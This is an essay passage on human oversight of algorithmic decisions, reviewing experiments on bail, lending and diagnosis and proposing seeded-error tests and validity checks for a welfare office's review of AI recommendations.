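In Dane County, Wisconsin, the commissioners who run first hearings received a risk assessment of the defendant in a random half of cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the assessment changed their decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, commissioners released 45% without cash bail when they had the assessment and 58% when they did not. New criminal activity hardly changed, occurring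 in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

Danser and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well, and bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If the second reason is right, even a perfect judge with perfect advice could not have prevented much crime by setting bail differently. An outcome claim can therefore fail because the decision has little effect, however good the reviewer is.

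*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) is a separate analysis of decision accuracy, based on interim data from the same trial. It found that, across 1,891 first arrests, judges were wrong about as often with the score as without it. Automatically following the score's recommendations would have been worse than either, largely because they were harsher. In the cases that judges decided without seeing the score, the recommendation was cash bail about 36% of the time, whereas the judges imposed it 25% of the time.

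This seems to conflict with Angelova and colleagues, who found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The two studies covered different courts and algorithms, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held release rates equal, so being too harsh could not count against the algorithm, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as given. An algorithm could easily rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case the court should probably change the threshold, which is a decision for whoever runs the system, not for a judge in a single hearing.

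*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,855 cases from a Utah trial that randomly assigned each defendant to a judge with or without the same assessment. The judges were harsher than the assessment. When it recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for those who had. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad it is to impose bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The worse that is, the better the decisions made with the assessment look. The paper uses the trial to illustrate a method and is not a final evaluation of the trial.

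In most places that use these tools, the recommendations are only advisory. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* says that judges frequently ignore them, so the tools have done little to reduce money bail and detention. The recommendations were also advisory in the Wisconsin and Utah trials. A judicial officer made the decision in both halves of each trial, so the researchers randomised the advice but not who had the authority to decide.

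### Experiments that change who decides

Testing authority itself requires varying who has the final say, which few experiments do. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and most of the research varied features such as explanations or confidence displays. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lists 20 types of decision authority, of which researchers have tried only a handful. A human makes the decision in ten of them and an AI in the other ten, while the other party may approve, veto, observe or do nothing.

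One of the most direct comparisons is a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed stock for a simulated business. In Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, each participant played under three arrangements in random order, and the researchers also ran the software without anyone. Higher scores mean more profit:

| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Person, after a standard formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
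| Person, after a language model's recommendation | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model alone | 0.482 |

In one experiment, people with the final say improved on the language model's score by about 11%, while people who could only guide the model did not improve on its score. Participants helped most when the model had misinterpreted the situation, for example when it failed to detect that a delivery had been lost. This is good evidence for human authority in one kind of task, but the two groups also differed in how often they were involved. Participants with the final say acted in every period, while those who gave guidance could step in only every fourth period, which may partly explain the difference in results.

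An experiment in lending is closer to the benefits officer's work. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that lenders' changes to the recommended credit limits preceded larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. The power to adjust the AI's output seems to have been useful here.

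*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders. Loans that an algorithm approved earned 10.2% more profit than loans that human underwriters approved, and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The algorithm and the underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones. Organisations often send difficult cases to people, and this result suggests that they should check whether people handle those cases better.

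These findings can both be right, because Costello's lenders adjusted a machine's score, while the car lender's underwriters made decisions in place of the machine. The person's own incentives probably matter too. In the car loan experiment, the gap was wider where underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Similarly, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found in a company's records of small business loans that loan officers added less profit when their interests differed from the company's. The officers added more when a decision depended on information that is hard to put into a database. Because this study was not an experiment, other differences between the loans may explain part of the result.

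*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) may come closest to testing a veto. It compares an AI that advises, an AI that works as a peer, and an AI that decides under human supervision. In the peer condition, the more confident party determined the answer. But the experiment is mainly about how an AI's confidence affects people's self-confidence, and it does not isolate the effect of a veto.

Another option is to involve two people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The study reanalysed ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting false headlines. It calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided, and compared this with the usual arrangement in which one person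 sees the AI's advice and decides. The two-person arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When people received correct advice that contradicted their own view, they adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI in 71% of such disagreements. When the AI was wrong, people with advice rejected it 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person, so accuracy on these cases was about 12 points lower with two people than with one. Two people were still more accurate overall because the AI was right on 77% of cases. If these gains and losses stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI was right on less than about 53% of cases.

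A welfare office that adopted this arrangement would make fewer wrong decisions overall but might correct fewer of the AI's errors. It would also need a second officer for the disagreements, which made up between 22% and 49% of cases in the datasets. Berger and colleagues calculated the results from people who had worked alone, so they don't show how a second officer would behave if she knew that her colleague and the system had disagreed.

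### Remedies

The two-person arrangement may help to explain why judging first did not work in the heart-sound trial. In both, a person forms an independent view. But in the trial, the same person then saw the AI's answer and could abandon her own before the final decision, which limits the benefit of judging independently first.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation, but this is a correlation across experiments that may have differed in other ways. An explanation could also improve average results by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, which would not help when the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says that explanations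 do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Among the expert dermatologists in Berger and colleagues' data, explanations had no benefit over advice alone.

"Training" covers several remedies. Professional experience gave some protection in the mammogram study, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that training level had a strong protective effect among 20 radiology residents who read written cases. Neither result shows that a short course on AI would help, because years of practice teach people to judge the case itself. The study of real-time diagnostic support mentions recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more after AI literacy training. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias in the résumé experiment fell by 13% when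 participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, but this effect within one session may well fade before the next hiring round.

A workplace field experiment gives some support for encouraging people to disagree with AI. In the experiment, by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). This is promising because encouragement costs organisations little and because they often do the reverse, by making it slower to override a recommendation than to accept it. Encouragement might work less well for officers who have no time to act on it.

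Laws and company policies rely on accountability more than any other remedy, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. A researcher could tell a random half of reviewers that they will have to justify their decisions to a senior colleague, then compare how often each group catches the system's errors. Reviewers who expect to justify their decisions might read the files more carefully, or they might accept more recommendations because agreeing with the system is easier to defend.

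### When the AI is the better judge

Where an AI is more accurate than its reviewers, these experiments are serious evidence against giving the reviewers the final say. Suppose the system alone would make 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 claims, and a reviewing officer's changes raise that to 70. Her authority then leaves 20 more claimants with a wrong decision. An office that defends this authority should be able to say what those claimants, or anyone else, gain in return. As AI improves, it will be more accurate than its reviewers in more kinds of decision.

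One argument for human review is that it protects against rare failures. In the heart-sound trial, leaving the decision to people lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI was working well and raised it by 58 points when the AI failed completely. Assuming the AI is always in one of those two states, human review would, by a rough calculation, raise overall accuracy only if the AI failed on more than about 13% of cases. If a mistake during a failure did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would drop to about 1.4%. The argument is therefore reasonable for decisions where a malfunction could be disastrous, but weak where errors during a failure are no worse than usual.

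But most participants in that trial never noticed that the AI was failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better able to detect such failures, because they can monitor results across many patients. A welfare office might get more protection from a small team that checks a random sample of claims every week than from an officer who approves each one.

A second answer is that accuracy is too narrow a standard. The Utah analysis shows that the better arrangement can depend on how much weight one gives to unnecessary bail, and an algorithm cannot settle what that weight should be. This strongly supports human authority over the system's aims. It supports authority over single cases less strongly, because 50 officers who each apply their own weights will treat similar claimants differently.

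Legitimacy is another reason to give a human the final say. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically accountable, and people may reasonably want somebody to answer for a decision that changes their lives. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how far customers of a large European savings bank followed investment advice that came either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. Contrary to a common concern, the bankers did not inefficiently override the AI. If that holds elsewhere, a human can sometimes have the final say with little or no loss of accuracy. But following the advice shows only that customers accepted the arrangement, which could still treat them badly.

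The right to be heard belongs to the person affected and does not depend on whether hearings improve decisions. A claimant may have an explanation that is not in the file, and may value the chance to give it even if she loses. Giving a human the final say does not guarantee her that chance. The judges in Utah made their first bail decisions from paper files, without a statement from the defendant or a lawyer. A welfare office could instead let the system's recommendations take effect and offer each rejected claimant a prompt hearing with an officer who can reverse the decision. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and Canada's directive would forbid it for the most serious decisions.

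## How to test whether reviewers catch AI errors

Results from experiments on radiologists, judges and loan officers vary too much to predict how well the staff of one welfare office will catch their own system's errors. The office can find out by secretly adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to its officers' work and counting how many they correct. Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for at least two decades. Making the test realistic and keeping the planted errors from reaching real claimants are harder than counting the corrections.

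### Checklists and performance tests

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that the officer knows about automation bias, has had training on the system's limits and has a stop button. An auditor running a performance test would have her oversee the system for a set period and record whether she notices wrong outputs and overrides them correctly.

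Checklists are cheap and quick, but an office that gives its officers ninety seconds per claim could tick all three items. An auditor could also keep adding items, such as skills or the length of a shift, with no clear place to stop. Performance tests measure what the law is supposed to achieve, but they need people who can run and interpret user studies, and a result from one workplace may not apply in another. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat either kind of check.

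One proposal is to combine checklists with performance tests, for instance by running a performance test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. It would be better to use the checklist first to rule out arrangements that cannot work, since there is little point in measuring how many errors reviewers catch if the override field is broken. The next step would be to test performance wherever a missed error could do serious harm. The draft European standard prEN 18229-3 may eventually require something similar under its heading on testing for automation bias.

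Organisations should also set the pass mark before they see the results. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation could justify its choice in hindsight as the best available.

The results should also include cost. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for evaluating AI agents in businesses, scores an agent together with its human reviewers and reports how reliable the combination is, how much reviewing it needs and what it costs to run. A welfare office needs all three figures because its officers could achieve an excellent catch rate by redoing every claim, but the system would then save no time.

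### Fictional threats in airport baggage

At many airports, software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without it, because a bag with a fictional gun may also contain a real knife. The airport records her hit rate, the share of fictional threats she finds, which corresponds to the officer's catch rate. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a threshold.

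*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' hit rates with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of passing a covert test, so the hit rate does measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, lower than their hit rate on fictional ones. An airport therefore shouldn't assume that a screener who finds 90% of fictional threats would find 90% of real ones.

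This is partly because some fictional threats are too easy. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. The average hit rate at the airport rose over the four years, and once it passed 90% it was hard to tell good screeners from excellent ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of representative threats, which would help with both unrealistic and repeated images.

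A more basic weakness is that the airport's system kept no usable record of false alarms, so it could not have revealed a screener who got a perfect hit rate by pressing the button for every bag.

Fictional threats also change the performance they are used to measure, because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and adding fictional threats makes threats more common. This is good for security, but the measured hit rate is that of screeners who expect to see a threat fairly often.

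### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects companies to test a new control room as a whole, including its equipment, procedures and operators. Crews work in a simulator that closely matches the plant, including its lighting and noise. They face instrument failures, sudden jumps in workload, automatic systems that they must monitor, and situations designed to provoke mistakes. The people who run the test must have had no part in the design, and the company may not handpick crews known to be good.

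For each measure, the company states what counts as acceptable and why. The standard may come from an engineering requirement, a system that people already accept, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. The company also specifies which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the crew's performance. It must resolve any failure on a pass/fail measure before the NRC will accept the design.

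O'Hara and Wachtel argue in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems* that testers should start by assuming that performance is unacceptable, so that the burden of proof is on whoever claims otherwise. Most organisations instead assume that human review works, until something goes wrong.

The method has well-known limits. Only a few crews take part and each faces different scenarios, so testers often have too little data for proper statistics and must rely partly on judgement. Operators who know they are being watched may try harder than usual. A simulator also lacks the commercial pressure to keep a real plant running, and a welfare office would have the same problem if it tested officers in a training room with no queue. Companies also tend to run these tests late, when design faults are expensive to fix. Idaho National Laboratory has looked at how to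 spread the tests across the design process.

### Medical devices

Medical device makers test whether people can use a product without making dangerous mistakes. The main US guidance is the Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). The agency revised it in August, but according to Research Collective, a human factors firm, the approach to validation has not changed since the 2016 version.

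For usability tests of medical devices, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. They use the final design in realistic conditions to carry out every task where a mistake could cause serious harm. Some time should pass between training and the test, because people forget what they have learned. The testers watch for mistakes and then interview the participants, who sometimes haven't noticed their own errors.

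The testing has no numerical pass mark. The FDA calls it "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise", meant to find and remove the causes of mistakes. If serious mistakes persist, the maker must show that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

Device tests work well for finding a confusing screen but poorly for estimating how often people make mistakes. If 1% of users make a particular mistake, a test with 15 people has only a 14% chance of revealing it. Outsourced Pharma (2019) raises the same concern about small samples. Slides from the US National Academies estimate that studies with adequate statistical power would need hundreds or thousands of participants, and note that qualitative criteria are less of a burden on manufacturers. Device tests are therefore a good model for choosing which errors to test, but an office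 that wants to know its catch rate needs a quantitative test.

### Choosing the errors and the pass marks

The welfare office should first decide which errors are harmful enough to test. Refusing someone who qualifies clearly is, but misspelling a street name probably is not. The office should then list how the system could make a harmful error, such as by overlooking a consultant's letter, counting an income twice or applying last year's rules. Errors found through appeals are the best source of examples because they actually happened.

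The list should include errors that are easy to overlook. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who checked the work of AI agents missed small errors with large effects. Some of the office's seeded errors should therefore be visible only in the full file, since an officer who reads only the summary could catch all the others.

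The office then needs a minimum catch rate and a maximum wrongful override rate. It needs both because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, good oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

The two limits depend on each other. With H and F again standing for the catch rate and the wrongful override rate, and p for the share of claims on which the AI is wrong, the officer's review removes pH errors per claim and adds (1 − p)F. If both kinds of error are equally bad, review reduces errors only if

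F < pH / (1 − p).

If the AI is wrong on 5% of claims and an officer catches 90% of its errors, her overrides do more good than harm only if F, the share of correct AI decisions she wrongly overrides, is below about 4.7%. If the AI improves until it is wrong on only 0.5% of claims, the limit falls to about 0.45%. An officer whose catch rate and F stay the same could therefore go from helping claimants to harming them as the AI improves. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrongful override, the limit is ten times higher.

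Suppose the office requires a catch rate of at least 90% and a wrongful override rate of at most 1%. An AI that is wrong on 5% of claims would make 50 errors in 1,000 claims. An officer who just met both limits would leave about 5 of those errors uncorrected and add about 10 new ones, for a total of about 15 wrong decisions instead of the 50 there would be without review. The office could also require that claimants get no more wrong decisions than they did before it installed the AI.

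### Running the test

To create a seeded error, the office could copy a closed claim whose right answer is known, change the personal details, and attach a wrong recommendation and a summary that makes it look plausible. The copy then goes into the officer's normal queue.

Seeded errors should be about as rare as the system's own errors. If an officer handles 20 claims a day and one in every 50 contains a seeded error, she will see ten seeded errors in 25 working days. Seeding errors more often would make the test shorter and cheaper, but she would soon learn to expect them.

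Her workload should also stay the same during the test, with the usual targets and supervisor. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' hit rate started to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) put time pressure on participants who were checking an automatic grading system. They had 20 minutes for all the students' tests, because the professor in the scenario assumed that checking would be faster than grading. If the officer normally has ninety seconds per claim, a test that gives her ten minutes won't show how well she catches errors at her normal pace.

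Officers may know that the office runs such tests, but neither they nor their supervisors should know which claims are seeded. Supervisors who know might give hints, and O'Hara and Wachtel recommend keeping both testers and participants unaware where possible. The copies also need believable dates and reference numbers so that they don't stand out. If other officers in a small pilot can pick out the seeded claims better than chance, the copies need more work.

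The office also needs a comparison without the AI. It could send officers a random selection of claims, including copies of the seeded ones, with no recommendation or summary attached. If officers miss the consultant's letter just as often on these claims, automation bias is not the problem, and they may need more time or medical training. If they find it much more often without the AI, the recommendation is probably causing them to miss it.

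This comparison requires many more claims than measuring a catch rate does. Suppose officers make wrong decisions on 5% of claims without the AI and 3% with it. The office would need to know the correct decision for about 1,500 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

When scoring the test, the office should follow each claim to its final result. If an officer changes "refuse" to "pay" and her supervisor changes it back, the error stands even though the officer caught it. Recording both decisions would show which of them was at fault. To estimate the wrongful override rate, senior colleagues can re-examine the ordinary claims on which officers overrode the AI, without knowing which answer was the AI's and which was the officer's. The office can also insert closed claims with correct AI recommendations and see whether officers override them.

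Officers' own impressions cannot replace these scores. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If officers' true catch rate is 90%, the chance that they catch n independent errors in a row is 0.9ⁿ. The office wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a perfect score would be unlikely unless the true rate were higher. That requires

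n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) ≈ 28.4,

so 29 errors with no misses support a catch rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. Allowing a miss or requiring a higher catch rate makes the test longer:

| Required catch rate | Seeded errors if no misses are allowed | Seeded errors if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The shortest test would usually fail a group of officers that met the office's standard. Officers with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 29 errors only about 23% of the time. With 180 seeded errors and up to 11 misses allowed, the same group would pass about 80% of the time, and a group with a 90% catch rate would still pass less than 5% of the time.

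These figures assume that every result is independent, but results from the same officer tend to be alike because a careful officer is careful on most claims. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of results by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of seeded errors per officer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same officer. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 300 results from 30 officers carry as much information as about 107 independent ones. A perfect score would then be more than enough to support a 90% catch rate but not enough to support 99%, for which the office would need about 84 officers reviewing ten errors each.

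Testing more officers helps much more than showing each officer more errors. If results from the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, they can never provide more information than five independent results, however many errors she sees.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and a pilot should estimate the real figure. The first six months of Buser and colleagues' data imply a correlation of about 0.02, at which the 300 results would carry as much information as about 245 independent ones. But benefits officers may differ from one another more than the airport screeners in that study did, because the airport had selected, trained and certified all of its screeners. Different officers should also see different seeded errors. Otherwise the result depends heavily on which ten errors the office chose.

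An average can hide one very poor reviewer. If nine officers catch everything and the tenth catches nothing, the group's catch rate is 90%. The tenth officer would be easy to identify, but ranking officers whose abilities are closer takes far more data. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 fictional threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if the scores have consequences for individuals, which took between 159 and 324 threats. At one seeded error in 50 claims, an officer would need almost 400 working days to see 159 seeded errors. The office should therefore use the test to judge its review process, not to discipline individual officers.

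### Protecting claimants and reviewers

A seeded error must never affect a real person's benefits. Fictional claims are much safer than false recommendations on real claims, where a missed error could leave a claimant without money. Each fictional claim should carry a hidden marker that stops the software from sending a letter, making a payment or counting the claim in official statistics. The software should remove the claim only after the last person has dealt with it, so that the test includes any changes a supervisor makes. Every day, someone outside the test team should check that the number of fictional claims added equals the number removed plus the number still in the queue.

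If the office does alter a recommendation on a live claim, it should follow the airports' example and have someone decide the claim again with the error removed. This should probably be a different officer, because the first has already seen the wrong recommendation.

An officer who checks a fictional claim carefully may try to telephone the claimant or write to the doctor, and so discover the test before less careful colleagues do. The NRC expects testers to script answers for the people a crew might contact outside the control room, and the welfare office could do the same.

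To protect the officers as well, the office should tell them and their union that it seeds claims, what it records and how it will use the results. The FDA advises device makers to consult an ethics board about safeguards such as informed consent, and it would be sensible for the office to do the same. Fictional claims based on real files contain health information, so changing the names may not be enough to protect the original claimants. The test also takes officers' time away from real claimants. If one claim in 50 is seeded, the test uses about 2% of their working time, not counting the comparison group and the people who prepare the cases.

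### When to test again

Regulators of medical devices and nuclear plants base the need for new tests on what has changed. In May, the FDA (2026) announced final guidance on the human factors information that device makers should submit. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026), a maker first considers whether it has changed the user interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling. If the change affects a critical task, the maker decides whether to submit new test data by considering the interface's history and complexity and whether existing safeguards are adequate. For nuclear plants, the NRC looks for changes to operators' tasks or workload, and might not require a new test for minor ones.

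An AI system needs an additional trigger because a new model can make different errors while the officer's screen looks exactly the same. A welfare office might use these rules:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or refusal threshold | The errors may be different, rarer or harder to spot | Errors that the new version makes |
| New staff | The old result describes other people | The same kinds of error, with the new officers |
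| More claims per officer | Officers have less time to read each file | The full test at the new workload |
| New screen or summary | Evidence may be easier or harder to find | Errors that depend on the changed display |
| New type of claim | Officers and the system may both be less reliable | New errors specific to that type |

An office could also seed errors into claims continuously. If 30 officers each handled 20 claims a day and one claim in 50 contained a seeded error, the office would collect 12 results a day, or 300 in five weeks. It might then notice a decline in the share of errors caught that none of the listed changes explains, such as one caused by officers gradually coming to trust the system too much.

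If a welfare office fails its test and responds with more training, it should test its officers again afterwards to check that the training worked. The FDA likewise does not accept a device maker's promise of more training without data showing that the training works.

### What a pass supports

The setting of the test determines which claim it supports. If officers catch the errors in a training room with their usual time and information, this is good evidence for the capacity claim. It is weaker evidence for the exercise claim, because they risked nothing by disagreeing with the system. If they catch the errors in their normal queue, with real targets and a real supervisor, this supports both claims.

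The outcome claim also requires the wrongful override rate and a baseline for comparison. To show that review improves on the AI alone, the office can compare the officers' final decisions with the system's recommendations on the same claims. To show that AI with human review improves on the old process, it needs the group of claims that officers decided without AI. Seeded claims can't be used to estimate how many errors the office makes overall, because the office chose how many to insert.

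Testing whether reviewers catch very rare errors is difficult. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that organisations use only AI systems that are very good at their task, which makes the remaining errors hard for overseers to detect. If the officer's system makes a harmful error once in 1,000 claims, she would need 500 working days to see ten errors seeded at that rate. Seeding errors more often would probably make her more alert than usual, so the office should treat the result as optimistic. It could also try several rates, such as one claim in 25, 50 and 100, to see whether officers catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer.

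Some claims have no agreed right answer. The office could have three experienced officers decide each test claim independently and keep only the claims they agree on, but the test result would apply only to clear-cut claims. Unfairness is even harder to plant in a test, because a slight bias may not be visible in any single claim.

Officers who know that the office tests them may also be more careful. If the office seeds claims permanently, this extra care becomes part of how they normally work, though it may fade if the seeding stops. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, so tests in a real queue would be a clear improvement.

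Finally, the office can only seed errors it has thought of. Its officers might catch every overlooked letter and still miss a fault that nobody expected, such as a software update that attaches one claimant's summary to another's file. So a few seeded errors should come from people outside the office who have not seen its list of errors.

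## How to validate a framework or an authority score

A seeded-error test can show that the officers in one welfare office catch most of their system's mistakes. Showing that a framework such as the Human Authority Index contributed to their success, or would work elsewhere, takes evidence from many offices, some with high scores and some with low ones. Even if that evidence showed that high-scoring offices usually catch more errors, any one of them could be an exception and would still need its own test.

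A framework that only helps people discuss authority needs little validation. A score needs much more, because a board may rely on it when deciding whether an office can safely use an AI system.

### Does the score measure authority?

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. An authority score could easily measure something else, such as workload, trust in the system or job control, which is how much say people have over their own work. Established questionnaires cover all three. Chirgwin suggests a standard workload questionnaire as one indicator for the index and includes perceived control in another of the index's dimensions, so some overlap is inevitable.

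Other surveys also blur these distinctions. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), which studies people who report illegal content with an AI's help, groups a question about how easily they could override the AI under "Trust/Control". But someone may find it easy to override a system because they don't trust it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependency separate, and warns that a trust score alone cannot establish good judgement.

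Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for this kind of test in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. They developed a questionnaire on how far people feel that an AI system shares their values, and gave it to 225 people along with questionnaires on trust, how creepy a technology seems and interest in technology. They calculated the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which is roughly the average correlation between questions on two different scales divided by the average correlation between questions on the same scale. A ratio near 1 means the two scales are hard to tell apart, and they set their limit at 0.85. The highest ratio was 0.76, between their scale and ratings of the system's reliability, so their scale is related to trust but distinct from it.

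Researchers could do the same with several hundred reviewers and an authority score. If the ratio with job control were above 0.85, the score would largely measure the same thing as job control.

A score should also change when authority does. Hegemann and colleagues showed participants a self-driving car making either a careful or a risky left turn, and the two groups' ratings of whether the car acted on their values differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. In a simulated benefits office, researchers could let one group's overrides stand and have a supervisor reverse most of the other group's, while keeping the workload the same. Similar authority scores in the two groups would count heavily against the score.

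Dropping questions whose answers don't fit the general pattern is common, but it is risky when validating an authority score. Hegemann and colleagues did this, and one of the questions they dropped asked whether the user could influence the system's decisions. The technique makes sense when the answers all reflect the same underlying perception. But the parts of authority can vary independently, since an office may have highly skilled officers and a broken override field. A statistician could then remove the override question because it correlated poorly with the rest, even though it matters most.

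### Does it cover what matters?

Content validity means that the questions cover everything the score is meant to measure. Hegemann and colleagues collected 1,429 questions from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 274, and asked seven experts to rate how relevant each one was and whether anything was missing. They kept the 106 questions with an average rating above the midpoint. The panel was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own professional network.

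For an authority score, the panel should include reviewers as well as experts, because reviewers know about obstacles that never appear in a policy. Researchers could ask 30 officers to describe the last time they doubted a recommendation and what they did, then compare the obstacles in these accounts with the questions in the index. If a third of the officers said that supervisors often reverse their overrides, this would show a serious gap, because none of the index's fourteen questions directly covers whether overrides stand.

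Like a standards committee's consensus, a good result here is still only informed opinion.

### Do independent assessors agree?

Two trained assessors should get similar results when they examine the same office separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of offices on which they agree, but this can be very misleading. Suppose each assessor passes 90% of offices. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an actual agreement of 85% is hardly impressive. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

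κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Weighted kappa is better for marks on an ordered scale, because it treats a disagreement between 7 and 8 points as less serious than one between 0 and 8. For example, in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), two researchers sorted programmers' messages to an AI agent and agreed on 75% of a sample, with a weighted kappa of 0.63.

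The usual measure of reliability for a total out of 100 is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between offices rather than from differences between assessors or random error. Suppose real differences have a variance of 100 and everything else has a variance of 50. The intraclass correlation is then 100/150, or 0.67, which many people would consider acceptable. But if a different assessor scores each office, two offices with identical authority could easily get totals up to 20 points apart. If one office scored 92 and another 75, a board could not be confident that the first had more authority.

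Researchers should use the version of the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement. Another version ignores the gap when one assessor always scores ten points lower than another. That gap doesn't affect how offices rank, but it can change which ones reach a pass mark.

The assessors should include people who had no part in designing the score, since its designers know what they meant by a "meaningful" override. In surgery, CheckPOINT is used to rate how well teams carry out a safety checklist. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) reports on its first use outside its developers' studies. Two raters watched recordings of teams and agreed well with each other, but each agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings. If an authority score had the same problem, whether an office passed could depend on when the assessor rated it.

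Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Two assessors who read the same false statement in an office's policy will agree perfectly about it.

### Does it predict what reviewers do?

A score has predictive validity if it forecasts something that matters. For an authority score, the most useful thing to forecast is the share of seeded errors an office catches. Assessors would score many offices, and some months later a separate team that did not know the scores would run the seeded-error tests. Incidents are a weaker standard because serious ones are rare and offices differ in how willing they are to report them.

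If scores and catch rates are unrelated, nobody should use the score to judge whether reviewers catch errors. It would also be disappointing if the score predicted catch rates no better than the average time per claim, which an office can easily get from its logs.

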